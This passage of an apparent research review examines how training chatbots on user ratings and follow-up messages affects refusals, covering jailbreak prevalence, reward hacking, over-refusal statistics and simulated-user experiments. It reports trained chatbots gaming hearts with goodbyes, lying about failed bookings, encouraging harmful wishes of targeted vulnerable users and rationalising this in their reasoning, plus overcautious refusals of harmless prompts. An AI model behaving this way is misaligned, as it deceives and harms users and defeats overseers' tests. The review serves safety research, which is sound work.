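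Explicit ratings are somewhat easier to interpret than messages. *Who's in Charge?* reports above-average approval for potentially disempowering conversations, based on more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The pattern held across topics, including when the chatbot made moral judgements for users. In a typical example, a user describes a quarrel with a partner, and the chatbot declares the partner a narcissist and writes the break-up message. A more careful chatbot might decline to judge someone it knows only from one side's account, so these ratings are relevant to a mild form of refusal.

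Users therefore don't always seem to give a thumbs down when a chatbot oversteps. A chatbot trained on these ratings might learn to judge people's partners more often.

The ratings can't show that users preferred those responses to more cautious ones, because users never saw the alternatives. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. The people who chose to rate may differ from those who didn't. Most important for refusal, the researchers screened out conversations where the user showed malicious intent, so the jealous user's request for monitoring software would probably not be in the data. The ratings come mainly from people who may be harming themselves or their relationships without meaning to.

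The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They created 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude write 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to pick the best one. This barely changed how often the answer was disempowering. Users viewed such conversations favourably, and the reward model apparently didn't favour them in the same way, but using it did little to reduce them either. The language model that judged the responses was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

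### Who tries to get past refusals

Trying to get past a refusal is fairly common among ordinary users. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week in mid-2024. About 42% of those who answered the question said a chatbot had refused them something, and roughly two-thirds of these, or about 28% of regular users, had tried to get the output anyway.

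The people who tried gave three main reasons about equally often: fun, curiosity about the chatbot's limits, and wanting specific information. Men and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were overrepresented, but none of the characteristics the researchers tested reliably predicted who would try.

Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to get something the chatbot had initially refused, including attempts by people with good reasons. One participant was writing a book and needed help with a gory scene. Another said that the chatbot had misunderstood the request and that they were "doing nothing wrong".

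A much smaller group repeatedly uses ready-made jailbreaks. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) searched their chat log for seven jailbreak prompts circulating online. They found 9,845 uses by at most 1,297 people, or 0.6% of about 205,000 users, an average of at least seven uses each. The numbers of people are approximate because the researchers identified users by IP address, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* warns is unreliable.

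A few persistent people can make refusal look more engaging than answering when a company counts messages instead of users. Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 people, of whom 95 leave and five retry ten times each. It answers another 100 people, of whom 30 send one more message each. Refusal keeps 5% of users and answering keeps 30%, but refusal produces 50 further messages and answering only 30. The company could count each person only once, but it would still be counting the five who retried as satisfied.

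The share of logged requests that count as harmful depends heavily on the definition. Zhao and colleagues found that at least one of two automatic tools flagged 10.5% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, but both tools agreed on only 3.7%. Of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 89% were sexual. Some of these may have been harmful, but many people write harmless sexual fiction.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations from six collections. In about 5%, the user's side was toxic, and in a third of those the chatbot's side was too. The researchers called these successful jailbreaks, whatever the user had intended. By this definition, a polite request for help with stalking would count as normal, and an erotic story that both sides treated as fiction could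 count as a jailbreak.

Creo and colleagues also tracked toxicity in WildChat over time. The chatbot's responses became less toxic in June 2023, probably because OpenAI updated its models, and mostly stayed that way. The toxicity of users' messages hardly changed. The people using the site may have changed, but there is no sign that demand for toxic content fell as the chatbot became less likely to supply it. A developer who kept training on user feedback would probably have remained under pressure to comply with such requests.

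This pressure would be hard to remove by filtering out suspicious-looking conversations, because Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts differed little from ordinary conversations in vocabulary, readability and other measures of complexity. Filtering by tone would cause different mistakes. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an audit of 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS, separates hostility towards a chatbot from attempts to coerce it and from requests for harmful content. A filter for insults might discard useful feedback from a programmer swearing about a bug and keep the thumbs up from someone who politely asked how to read a partner's messages.

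## Training studies that used real users' feedback

In three studies, researchers trained reward models on real chatbot users' reactions and reported the effects on safety. In all three, users' reactions alone were a poor guide to what a chatbot should refuse, and the researchers also needed judgments from annotators, written rules or another AI model. The results seem to conflict on how hard the problem is to fix. Meta's researchers removed suspect examples from their data and gained almost nothing. A team at Tsinghua University corrected about 572 of 186,000 labels. Its reward model had usually scored answers to sensitive requests above refusals, but after the correction it usually scored refusals higher.

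### What BlenderBot's users flagged

In August 2022, Meta released a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website, where American adults could talk to it and rate its messages thumbs up or thumbs down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes how Meta used 227,637 of these conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Both chatbots are far weaker than current ones, and safety here mostly meant avoiding offensive remarks, not withholding dangerous instructions. The study is still useful because few others compare users' ratings with other people's judgments of the same messages.

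Many visitors tried to provoke the chatbot. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of 60,128 conversations, or 26%. The share would be 42% with a cut-off of 2%, and 47% with a cut-off of 1%.

Users who pressed thumbs down could give a reason, and they marked 2,272 of the chatbot's messages, about one in 1,200, as "inappropriate". Three crowdworkers then judged each of these messages, and by majority vote they rated 45.8% good and 54% bad. Among messages that users hadn't rated, crowdworkers rated 17.5% bad, so the flags did carry some information. Flags from adversarial conversations were only slightly less reliable than the others. A developer could reasonably use such flags to decide which messages to check, but nearly half would be wrong if treated as final judgments.

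The researchers also trained several versions of a reward model to sort messages into good and bad. They tested each version on website messages whose quality three annotators had agreed on, and on a public collection of safe and unsafe messages.

| Training data | Accuracy on general quality | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' thumbs, without unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
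| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and the filtered thumbs | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, thumbs and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Removing unreliable users to defend against trolls improved safety accuracy by only 0.3 points. The crowdworkers' labels did much better than the users' thumbs ratings, although there were four times as many ratings. On general quality, even 1,931 crowdworker labels gave slightly higher accuracy than about 80,000 thumbs ratings (82.5% against 80.7%).

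When the researchers added the filtered thumbs ratings to the crowdworkers' labels, the reward model became slightly better at judging general quality but 2.8 points worse at judging safety. Users' ratings may therefore weaken what the model learns about safety from crowdworkers, as well as leaving a gap for them to fill. The drop in safety judgment is small, though, and comes from a single comparison.

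The 98.2% score is probably too high. The added safety datasets included training examples from the same public collection as the safety test, so the reward model had been trained on very similar material. The test of general quality also treated annotators' judgments as the right answers, which favours a reward model trained on similar labels. If a user enjoys a rude joke and gives it a thumbs up, the test counts that rating as wrong when annotators disapproved of the joke.

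### Showing the chatbot what to say instead

Even the reward model with 98.2% accuracy didn't make the chatbot safer. The researchers used it to label BlenderBot's past messages as good or bad, then trained a smaller version of the chatbot to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones. For the bad messages, they used Cringe loss, which makes each word of the message less probable relative to another word the chatbot might have used.

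They then tested the chatbot at four levels of difficulty, from friendly conversations to hostile ones. In the hardest conversations, at least 5% of the messages had broken safety rules and the reward model had marked the chatbot's original reply as bad. Training lowered the share of safe replies in these conversations from 64.2% to 59.8%. The percentages in this test are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 replies per level, so the drop could be due to chance. But there was no sign of the improvement one would expect from a reward model trained partly on safety.

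The researchers suggest two explanations. The reward model scored many qualities besides safety, and some of the messages it marked as good may have been unsafe. They then tested several ways of adding safety examples to the same training.

| Training | Safe replies in the hardest conversations | Reward model's score in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Good and bad messages, as labelled by the reward model | 59.8% | 90.4% |
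| The same, plus a penalty for known unsafe replies | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| The same, plus one stock safe reply | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| The same, plus stock replies that mention the topic | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| The same, plus a penalty for using those replies in safe conversations | 99.6% | 90.4% |

(Each row from the third onwards adds something different to the training in the second row, except that the last builds on the one before it.)

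Penalising unsafe replies brought safety back to about its original level but also made the chatbot write incoherent messages. The researchers think it had learned what not to say without enough examples of what to say instead. They then replaced the unsafe replies in the training data with a stock message that called the subject sensitive and suggested talking about something else. This made almost every reply safe, but the chatbot used the stock message so often in harmless conversations that its score fell sharply. It needed examples of when not to refuse as well as when to refuse.

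Users supplied the difficult conversations. Researchers wrote the stock refusals, and a safety classifier flagged which conversations needed them. The same classifier also graded the results, so the figures above 99% may be somewhat too high.

Users did help to improve the classifier. The researchers had trained it on website conversations labelled by crowdworkers, which raised its score on such conversations from 51 to 98 out of 100. The starting score was low partly because the old classifier had been running on the website, so any unsafe messages that got through were ones it had missed. Still, the classifier learned a lot from how real people provoke a chatbot, and a company can get this benefit without training on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

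### Hearts as part of the reward

Han and colleagues tested users' reactions as a reward in a real product, Meta AI, and included a separate safety reward from the start. They trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's messages to predict which ones users would give a heart. Because only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, they oversampled those messages until they made up 10% of the data. They used all the other messages as negative examples.

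The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. But it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The researchers used a lightweight safety classifier to try to remove the examples responsible, but saw only marginal gains. They left most of the data as it was and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

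The researchers trained three chatbots from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which Meta had already taught to follow instructions. For each prompt, each chatbot wrote four responses and learned from the best one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

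| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Unsafe responses on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The gain from the smaller weight was barely distinguishable from chance. Users gave most of the extra hearts in role-play, conversations about relationships and casual chat, where the new versions sounded more cheerful.

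The rate of unsafe responses rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about 12% in relative terms, with the smaller weight on hearts, but tripling the weight didn't raise it further. If hearts were teaching the chatbot to comply with harmful requests, we would expect the larger weight to produce more unsafe responses. Han and colleagues suggest instead that training has a limited budget, so optimizing for hearts leaves less for safety and helpfulness. A comparison with an unrelated extra reward, such as one for rhyming, could distinguish the two explanations. The increase could also be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because the paper doesn't give the number of safety prompts.

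The safety reward was limited because each of the three rewards scored responses only to its own set of prompts. The safety reward's prompts were deliberately dangerous requests, while the heart reward's were requests from real users. If one of those users had asked how to read a partner's messages, only the heart reward would have scored the response. The chatbot would have had to generalise from the safety prompts to refuse this request, and the heart reward might have encouraged it to comply.

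The reward hacking with goodbyes was easier to trace. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the response that scored well for hearts answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The researchers noticed this because "bye" is easy to count. A gradual loss of refusals on unusual requests would be much harder to spot in a live test that measured hearts.

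The study therefore supports the limited claim that a model which had already learned to refuse kept most of its safety when hearts made up a modest part of the reward, alongside annotators' judgments. Han and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on hearts alone, so we don't know how much safety it would have lost without the other rewards.

### The 572 corrected labels

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from users' follow-up messages in English and Chinese WildChat conversations. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

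OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b sorted the messages into five classes: outright rejection, correction of an error, no clear opinion, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. The researchers moved about 12,310 messages from the "no clear opinion" class into the positive classes because the user had praised an answer on a similar subject within two turns. They discarded the rest of that class, which left about 186,000 examples rated from 1 to 4.

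The reward model estimates the probability that the rating y will be above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score for an answer is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

which is the expected rating. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.5. A jealous user who responds to a refusal with "Useless, just tell me how" gives it a rating of 1, the same as a programmer who rejects code that doesn't work.

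The researchers noticed this problem when they read a sample of the messages, and had gpt-oss-120b review the negative examples. They instructed it to check whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful or sensitive. The instructions listed illegal acts, violence, self-harm, sexual content, personal information and hate speech. The review corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data.

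Peng and colleagues tested the effect on a public benchmark that pairs a refusal with an answer to the same prompt. The reward model should score the refusal higher for sensitive prompts and the answer higher for harmless ones. The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter reward model.

| Version of the reward model | Prefers refusal on sensitive prompts | Prefers answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
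| With corrected refusals and extra positive examples | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the corrected refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the extra positive examples | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the correction, the reward model did worse than chance on sensitive prompts. Training a chatbot with it would reward the chatbot for answering most of them. The correction changed accuracy on the other measures, chat, mathematics and code, by about a point at most.

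Correcting just 0.3% of the labels may have mattered so much because few of the examples were refusals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 1% of responses in WildChat. If the same was true of these 186,000 examples, there were fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the correction changed the labels on at least three in ten of them. There may also have been few refusals with good ratings to offset the bad ones, since users rarely thank a chatbot for refusing.

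The extra positive examples mattered as well as the correction. They had nothing to do with safety, yet leaving them out lowered the preference for refusal on sensitive prompts from 90.4% to 68.3%. This suggests that small changes in the data can greatly change how the reward model judges refusals. The paper reports one result per version, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between repeated training runs.

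Peng and colleagues also used their reward model to train a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chatbot wrote eight responses to each of about 20,000 prompts and learned to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. Its average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, with the largest gain on a writing test. But none of the benchmarks measured safety, and the prompts covered subjective tasks, mathematics and common-sense questions. The study shows that a few hundred labels can change which response a reward model scores higher, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on those scores would refuse harmful requests more often.

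### Why filtering failed and relabelling worked

Researchers at Meta and Tsinghua each used a different classifier to deal with users who had penalised correct refusals. They also started from different signals and did different things with the examples they found. The table includes BlenderBot 3x, whose researchers had a similar problem.

| | BlenderBot 3x | Han and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
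|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Thumbs up or down | Heart or no heart | User's next message |
| Sign of disapproval | Thumbs down | No heart | Rejection or correction |
| Classifier used in the repair | Safety classifier trained partly on labelled conversations | Lightweight safety classifier | gpt-oss-120b with written instructions |
| Repair | Added safe replies | Removed examples | Corrected labels |
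| Effect | Safe replies rose to about 99% | Marginal | Preference for refusal rose from 28.5% to 90.4% |
| Source of knowledge about what to refuse | Crowdworkers, safety datasets and researchers | Annotators, through the safety reward | gpt-oss-120b and its instructions |

The signal probably made a large difference. When a user complains about a refusal, a classifier can use the request to label the complaint as fair or unfair. Meta's heart data contained no complaints, so a correct refusal to help with spying looked the same as a good recipe that got no reaction.

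Removing examples is also a weaker fix than correcting them. Even if Meta had found and deleted every harmful request, the data would still have contained refusals of harmless requests, such as the question about killing a frozen program, and these would rarely have had hearts either. The reward model could have learned from them that apologies don't get hearts, and then scored refusals of harmful requests low too. Deletion removes some of the examples that teach the model to score refusals low, but it doesn't add any that teach it to score them high, as correcting labels does.

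The BlenderBot results fit this explanation. Penalizing unsafe replies left the chatbot about as unsafe as before, while training it on examples of good replies in the same situations made it almost completely safe by the researchers' measure.

The classifiers may also have mattered. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b were to identify refusals and judge the requests that prompted them. Han and colleagues don't explain what their lightweight classifier looked for. If it looked for harmful text, it could easily have missed a polite refusal, which contains none.

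An ambiguity in the Tsinghua paper makes it hard to choose between these explanations. In one place, the researchers say that they excluded the corresponding data from the uncorrected version. In another, they say that removing the correction left valid refusals with negative labels. If they excluded the 572 examples, the uncorrected version was a filtered version, and its score of 28.5% means that filtering failed at Tsinghua as well, so the two studies' results would be consistent. If the examples stayed in with the wrong labels, the comparison shows that correction works but not whether deletion would have worked.

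In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could train three reward models on the same set of complaints about refusals: one with the original labels, one with the unjustified complaints removed, and one with the labels on those complaints corrected. Repeating the test with hearts would show how much the results depend on the type of feedback. Meta could have used a stronger model to find correct refusals and label them as if users had given them hearts.

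However, that would no longer be learning refusal from users. Each of the 572 corrected labels contradicts the person who wrote the message. Through these labels, the reward model learned about harmful requests from gpt-oss-120b, which relied on its own training and the list in its instructions. The correction is therefore closer to a safety reward than it looks, although it puts the outside judgment into the training data instead of a separate score.

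### Newer studies of live conversations

Other recent studies of training on user conversations contain little about harmful requests. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models directly on users' follow-up messages, using 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. One of their models, Qwen3-8B, improved on every test of instruction-following, writing, mathematics, code and knowledge, but they didn't report a test of refusal.

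Suppose a chatbot declines to explain how to read a partner's messages, and the user writes, "Stop lecturing me and answer." If seeing this message makes the model less likely to refuse, training with this method should make such refusals rarer. If the model would still refuse, training should change little. Firmly established refusals should therefore survive better than hesitant ones, but nobody seems to have tested this on real complaints.

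Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to weaken a model's safety. They suggest adding principles to the prompt the model uses to reconsider its answer, but those principles would again have to come from someone other than the user.

Wang and colleagues tested chatbots on three safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and StrongReject, after training them with reward models built for incomplete feedback such as clicks. But they simulated the feedback from existing preference datasets. Simulated users could give positive feedback only to responses that the dataset already counted as good, so the simulation leaves out cases where real users approve of harmful answers.

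The most detailed account of a live product is by Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's chatbot characters. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up. In a small study, these predictions mostly agreed with a reward model trained on annotators' choices. But the researchers concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because a chatbot could exploit them too easily.

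Some of the reasons resemble Meta's experience with hearts. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the signal encouraged flattery. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings partly from the activity instead of the response. The model also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

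Nie and colleagues therefore used the predictions only to help rank candidate responses for the chatbot to imitate, and made annotators' preferences the main reward. Separate classifiers blocked unsafe prompts and responses, and each new version had to pass safety tests before release. This limits what user ratings could have taught the characters about harmful requests, since users couldn't rate blocked answers.

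### Complaints about unnecessary refusals

The uncorrected Tsinghua reward model scored the answer above the refusal on 97% of harmless prompts, the clearest evidence that user feedback can help detect over-refusal. After the correction, this fell to 72%, because the correction had made the model favour refusals more generally, even when refusing was wrong.

A reward model that always scored refusals lower would have been 100% accurate on harmless prompts, so the uncorrected model's 97% there is weak evidence that it can judge when to refuse. Given 100 sensitive and 100 harmless prompts, the uncorrected model would choose wrongly on about 72 sensitive prompts and 3 harmless ones, a total of 75. The corrected model would choose wrongly on about 10 sensitive prompts and 28 harmless ones, a total of 38. Correction therefore roughly halved the total errors but made errors on harmless prompts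 about nine times as common.

Which version is better depends on how often people send each kind of prompt and how much harm each error does. The corrected version would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 29% of prompts were sensitive, and the real share on most chatbots is presumably much lower. But helping someone stalk a partner is usually far worse than failing to explain a computer command, so a developer shouldn't count the errors equally.

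Some of the new errors may come from the instructions for gpt-oss-120b. They grouped all sexual content with violence and illegal acts, so the model would probably have marked the refusal of an ordinary love scene as correct. A narrower list might have preserved more of the useful feedback in users' complaints about refusals of harmless requests. The same instructions also told the model to identify refusals of safe requests. Developers could collect these by using complaints to find refusals worth checking and the model to check whether the complaints were fair.

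The product studies provide weaker evidence. In Han and colleagues' tests, hearts made at most a small difference to how often harmless prompts were refused. The refusal rate fell from 14.9% to 13.8% with the smaller weight on hearts, but was 14.6% with the larger weight.

Nie and colleagues report a much larger fall in false refusals among ordinary users, but annotators and a language model judged which refusals were false. In conversations from internal testing, false refusals rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions of the model and were still around 20% in the fifteenth. The researchers say they could correct overcautious safety training in later versions because they kept measuring it. They don't publish a matching figure for harmful requests that the characters answered, so we can't tell whether useful refusals also fell.

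The Tsinghua results suggest that a developer could avoid some of this trade-off by using the corrected reward model for sensitive requests and the uncorrected one for everything else. If a classifier could sort the requests perfectly, the combination would score refusals higher on 90.4% of sensitive prompts and answers higher on 97% of harmless ones. Real classifiers make mistakes, especially when someone disguises a request for spying instructions as a scene from a novel, so the actual result would be worse.

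## Training studies with simulated or hostile users

No published study seems to have retrained a safety-trained chatbot over many rounds on real users' reactions alone and then tested what it refuses. Researchers have instead used language models to simulate users. In the main experiment of this kind, a chatbot that had discouraged theft and drug use began encouraging them within a few rounds, even when only 2% of its simulated users rewarded such replies. Other researchers have tried to protect training from hostile users by checking whether each user's ratings agree with everyone else's. This works if most people who rate a given kind of prompt are helpful, which is doubtful for harmful requests.

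### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to 160 simulated users. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama, rated each conversation from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The ten highest-rated conversations counted as thumbs up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs down. A training method called KTO, which learns from individual thumbs up or down instead of comparisons between answers, then made replies like those in the top ten conversations more likely and replies like those in the bottom ten less likely. They repeated the process with each new chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

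| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Advice on trying something risky | Advice that led them to do it, because it went well | To play down the risks |
| Booking travel or tickets | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
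| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

In the therapy setting, the chatbot saw a profile of the user's history and character, followed by a message about a problem such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, wanted to hear that she could take medication from work, sell it and replace it after a win. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

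Most of these users wanted approval, not instructions, so these aren't quite the conversations a chatbot would normally refuse. But the chatbot had to withhold what the user wanted, and training on ratings taught it to stop withholding it. The experiment therefore shows how a chatbot can lose a behaviour close to refusal that it had learned from other training.

Before training, the chatbot had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. It changed in only a few rounds, although such a consistent model should in theory change slowly. The way the researchers chose examples may explain the speed. If just two of the 160 replies leaned towards the user's wish and got the highest ratings, they made up a fifth of the positive examples. Williams and colleagues also suggest that the method is good at finding small differences between acceptable replies. A slightly more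 sympathetic reply is selected in one round, and the next round builds on it.

### When 2% of users reward harmful replies

Some people in therapy prefer a hard truth to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. One group rewarded encouragement and had profiles implying that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other rewarded sound advice and had profiles implying that they could make their own decisions. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice.

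The simple theory of reward training predicts this sorting. The 98%'s ratings couldn't offset the 2%'s, because each group rated only the replies it received.

In a follow-up where half of the users rewarded harmful replies, the user profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue. The chatbot still learned to encourage the harmful wishes of people who liked red, so removing sensitive traits from a chatbot's memory would not reliably prevent this targeting. The chatbot learned to do this faster than when the profiles described gullibility, perhaps because describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.

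With no profile and only subtle differences in wording, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but did so easily from two. When both groups opened with identical messages, it could tell them apart only by what they wrote next. In that case, it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded such replies and in 20% of conversations with other users. Some people who wanted good advice got bad advice because the chatbot had misidentified them.

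Targeting also makes the damage hard to detect. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original. A test reveals the problem only if its prompts resemble messages from the users the chatbot has learned to treat differently.

### Why safety data and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two repairs. They first mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This barely reduced harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the repair had worked. One likely reason it did so little in the therapy setting is that the safety examples covered other kinds of conversation, so they did not directly counteract the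 users' ratings there. Meta's experiment with hearts had the same weakness.

The second repair used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of written principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a strict cut-off. They also tried keeping the harmful conversations as negative examples. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

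In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to question whether the user should make the trip, for example by citing the weather. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline replies that had passed the filter, then produced more harmful ones. This may be the more worrying failure, since a more accurate filter wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Similarly, in the studies with real users, removing or penalising bad examples helped less than correcting labels or adding good replies.

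Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports similar rationalising in models that researchers had trained to prefer either safe or risky options and then told to follow the opposite principles. This rationalising increased during training.

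### Repeating the experiment with other models

Williams and colleagues got similar results with three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the four settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, none newer than Llama 3. They made half of the users reward harmful or biased replies and measured how much worse each chatbot treated those users than the others. There seems to be no published repeat on a leading model from 2026.

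Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. They did more harm in the advice setting (+0.81) and were more biased in the political setting (+0.72).

The therapy and advice settings are similar, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find out why the results differed. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and greater harm. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only when the researchers also stated each user's vulnerability and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem better at acting on an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but also better at detecting from a user's tone that they want approval.

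The training method also matters. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO to compare five replies to the same message, whereas the earlier KTO training used the best and worst of 160 conversations. A rare harmful reply is less likely to appear among five replies, so the model's original safety training protects it more under GRPO. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that safety training did about as much harm in the therapy setting as the smallest safety-trained models.

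This protection does not always last through training. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no harmful targeting at the start and behaved well for the first half of training, but then quickly became more harmful than two smaller models. Two larger models from the same family also started with no harmful targeting, but ended with much less of it than the 4-billion-parameter model.

Eshuijs and colleagues also examined which features of a reply the simulated users rewarded. Words of caution and plain refusals such as "I cannot" lowered the rating in all three settings. Advice to see a professional lowered it in the therapy and advice settings, but asking the user a question raised it in both. A chatbot could therefore earn a better rating by asking questions, without encouraging harm, which may help explain why several larger models in the therapy setting got high ratings while doing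 little harm.

### How far to trust simulated ratings

The simulations show what training does if some users prefer harmful replies. They aren't evidence that real users do, because the researchers told the simulated users what to want. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky acts that always turn out well. They argue that the result needs only a small minority of users with these preferences. Some real users do reward chatbots for harmful replies. For example, Liu and colleagues reproduce a logged conversation in which a user praises a jailbroken answer.

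The 2% result is still better evidence of what can happen than of what will happen with real users. Real users rate few conversations, often carelessly, and their profiles don't divide them neatly into two types. In the simulation, every conversation received a rating, and the chatbot was trained on those with the most extreme ratings. When Eshuijs and colleagues compared their simulated ratings with those of a second language model, they found that even AI raters can disagree about these conversations.

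*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots, and GPT-4o played each person in a matching experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in much the same order as the real ones. But they were much worse than people's own earlier choices at predicting individual judgements, and they resembled one another more than real people do. Simulations may therefore be better at showing which way average ratings push a chatbot than at showing how it would treat a small group of users.

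The real participants also rewarded sycophancy, at least in the short term, which supports the direction of the simulated results. They talked about their values, controversial subjects and their emotional wellbeing. The study didn't test how they would rate refusals of harmful requests.

More realistic reactions can cause a different problem by making failures look like successes. *Learning through Discernment* describes a shopping assistant that learned each night from simulated customers who might thank it, complain, give up politely or leave without a word. In three of five runs, the software that classified these reactions labeled one to three polite goodbyes as successes on the first night. The assistant learned from those mislabeled failures, and its test scores fell almost to zero and never recovered. The other two runs nearly matched a version given the true outcomes. If a chatbot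 learned from refusals in this way, a disappointed "thanks anyway" could reinforce refusing, whether or not the request was harmful.

### When users praise refusals

Training on users' comments may not preserve refusals, even when users clearly approve of them. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) gave 20 harmful prompts to Qwen3 14B, which initially handled them all safely. Simulated users said they appreciated its refusals. The researchers then trained the model with a method like the one Kleine Buening and colleagues had applied to real conversations. The method moves the model towards the answer it would have given after seeing the user's comment. They repeated the process with each updated model.

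Compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31% to as much as 64%, even though praise should make refusals more common. These figures are close to the worst case because the researchers report each model at the stage of training where it scored as most harmful.

The comments' meaning seems to have mattered little. When the researchers replaced the simulated user with the word "Excellent", compliance reached 97%. The remark "I like Owls" raised another model's compliance from 26% to 89%. An explicit instruction not to help lowered compliance or left it about the same. The training method therefore probably caused the rise in compliance, and a conventional reward that scored refusals highly might not have the same effect. But the experiment shows that a developer can collect feedback that favours refusal and still produce a model that refuses less.

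### Detecting hostile raters

Developers could try to remove bad ratings before training. Ju and colleagues tested this in 2022 on a simpler task, training a small classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled correctly and assigned them to simulated users, half of whom were trolls.

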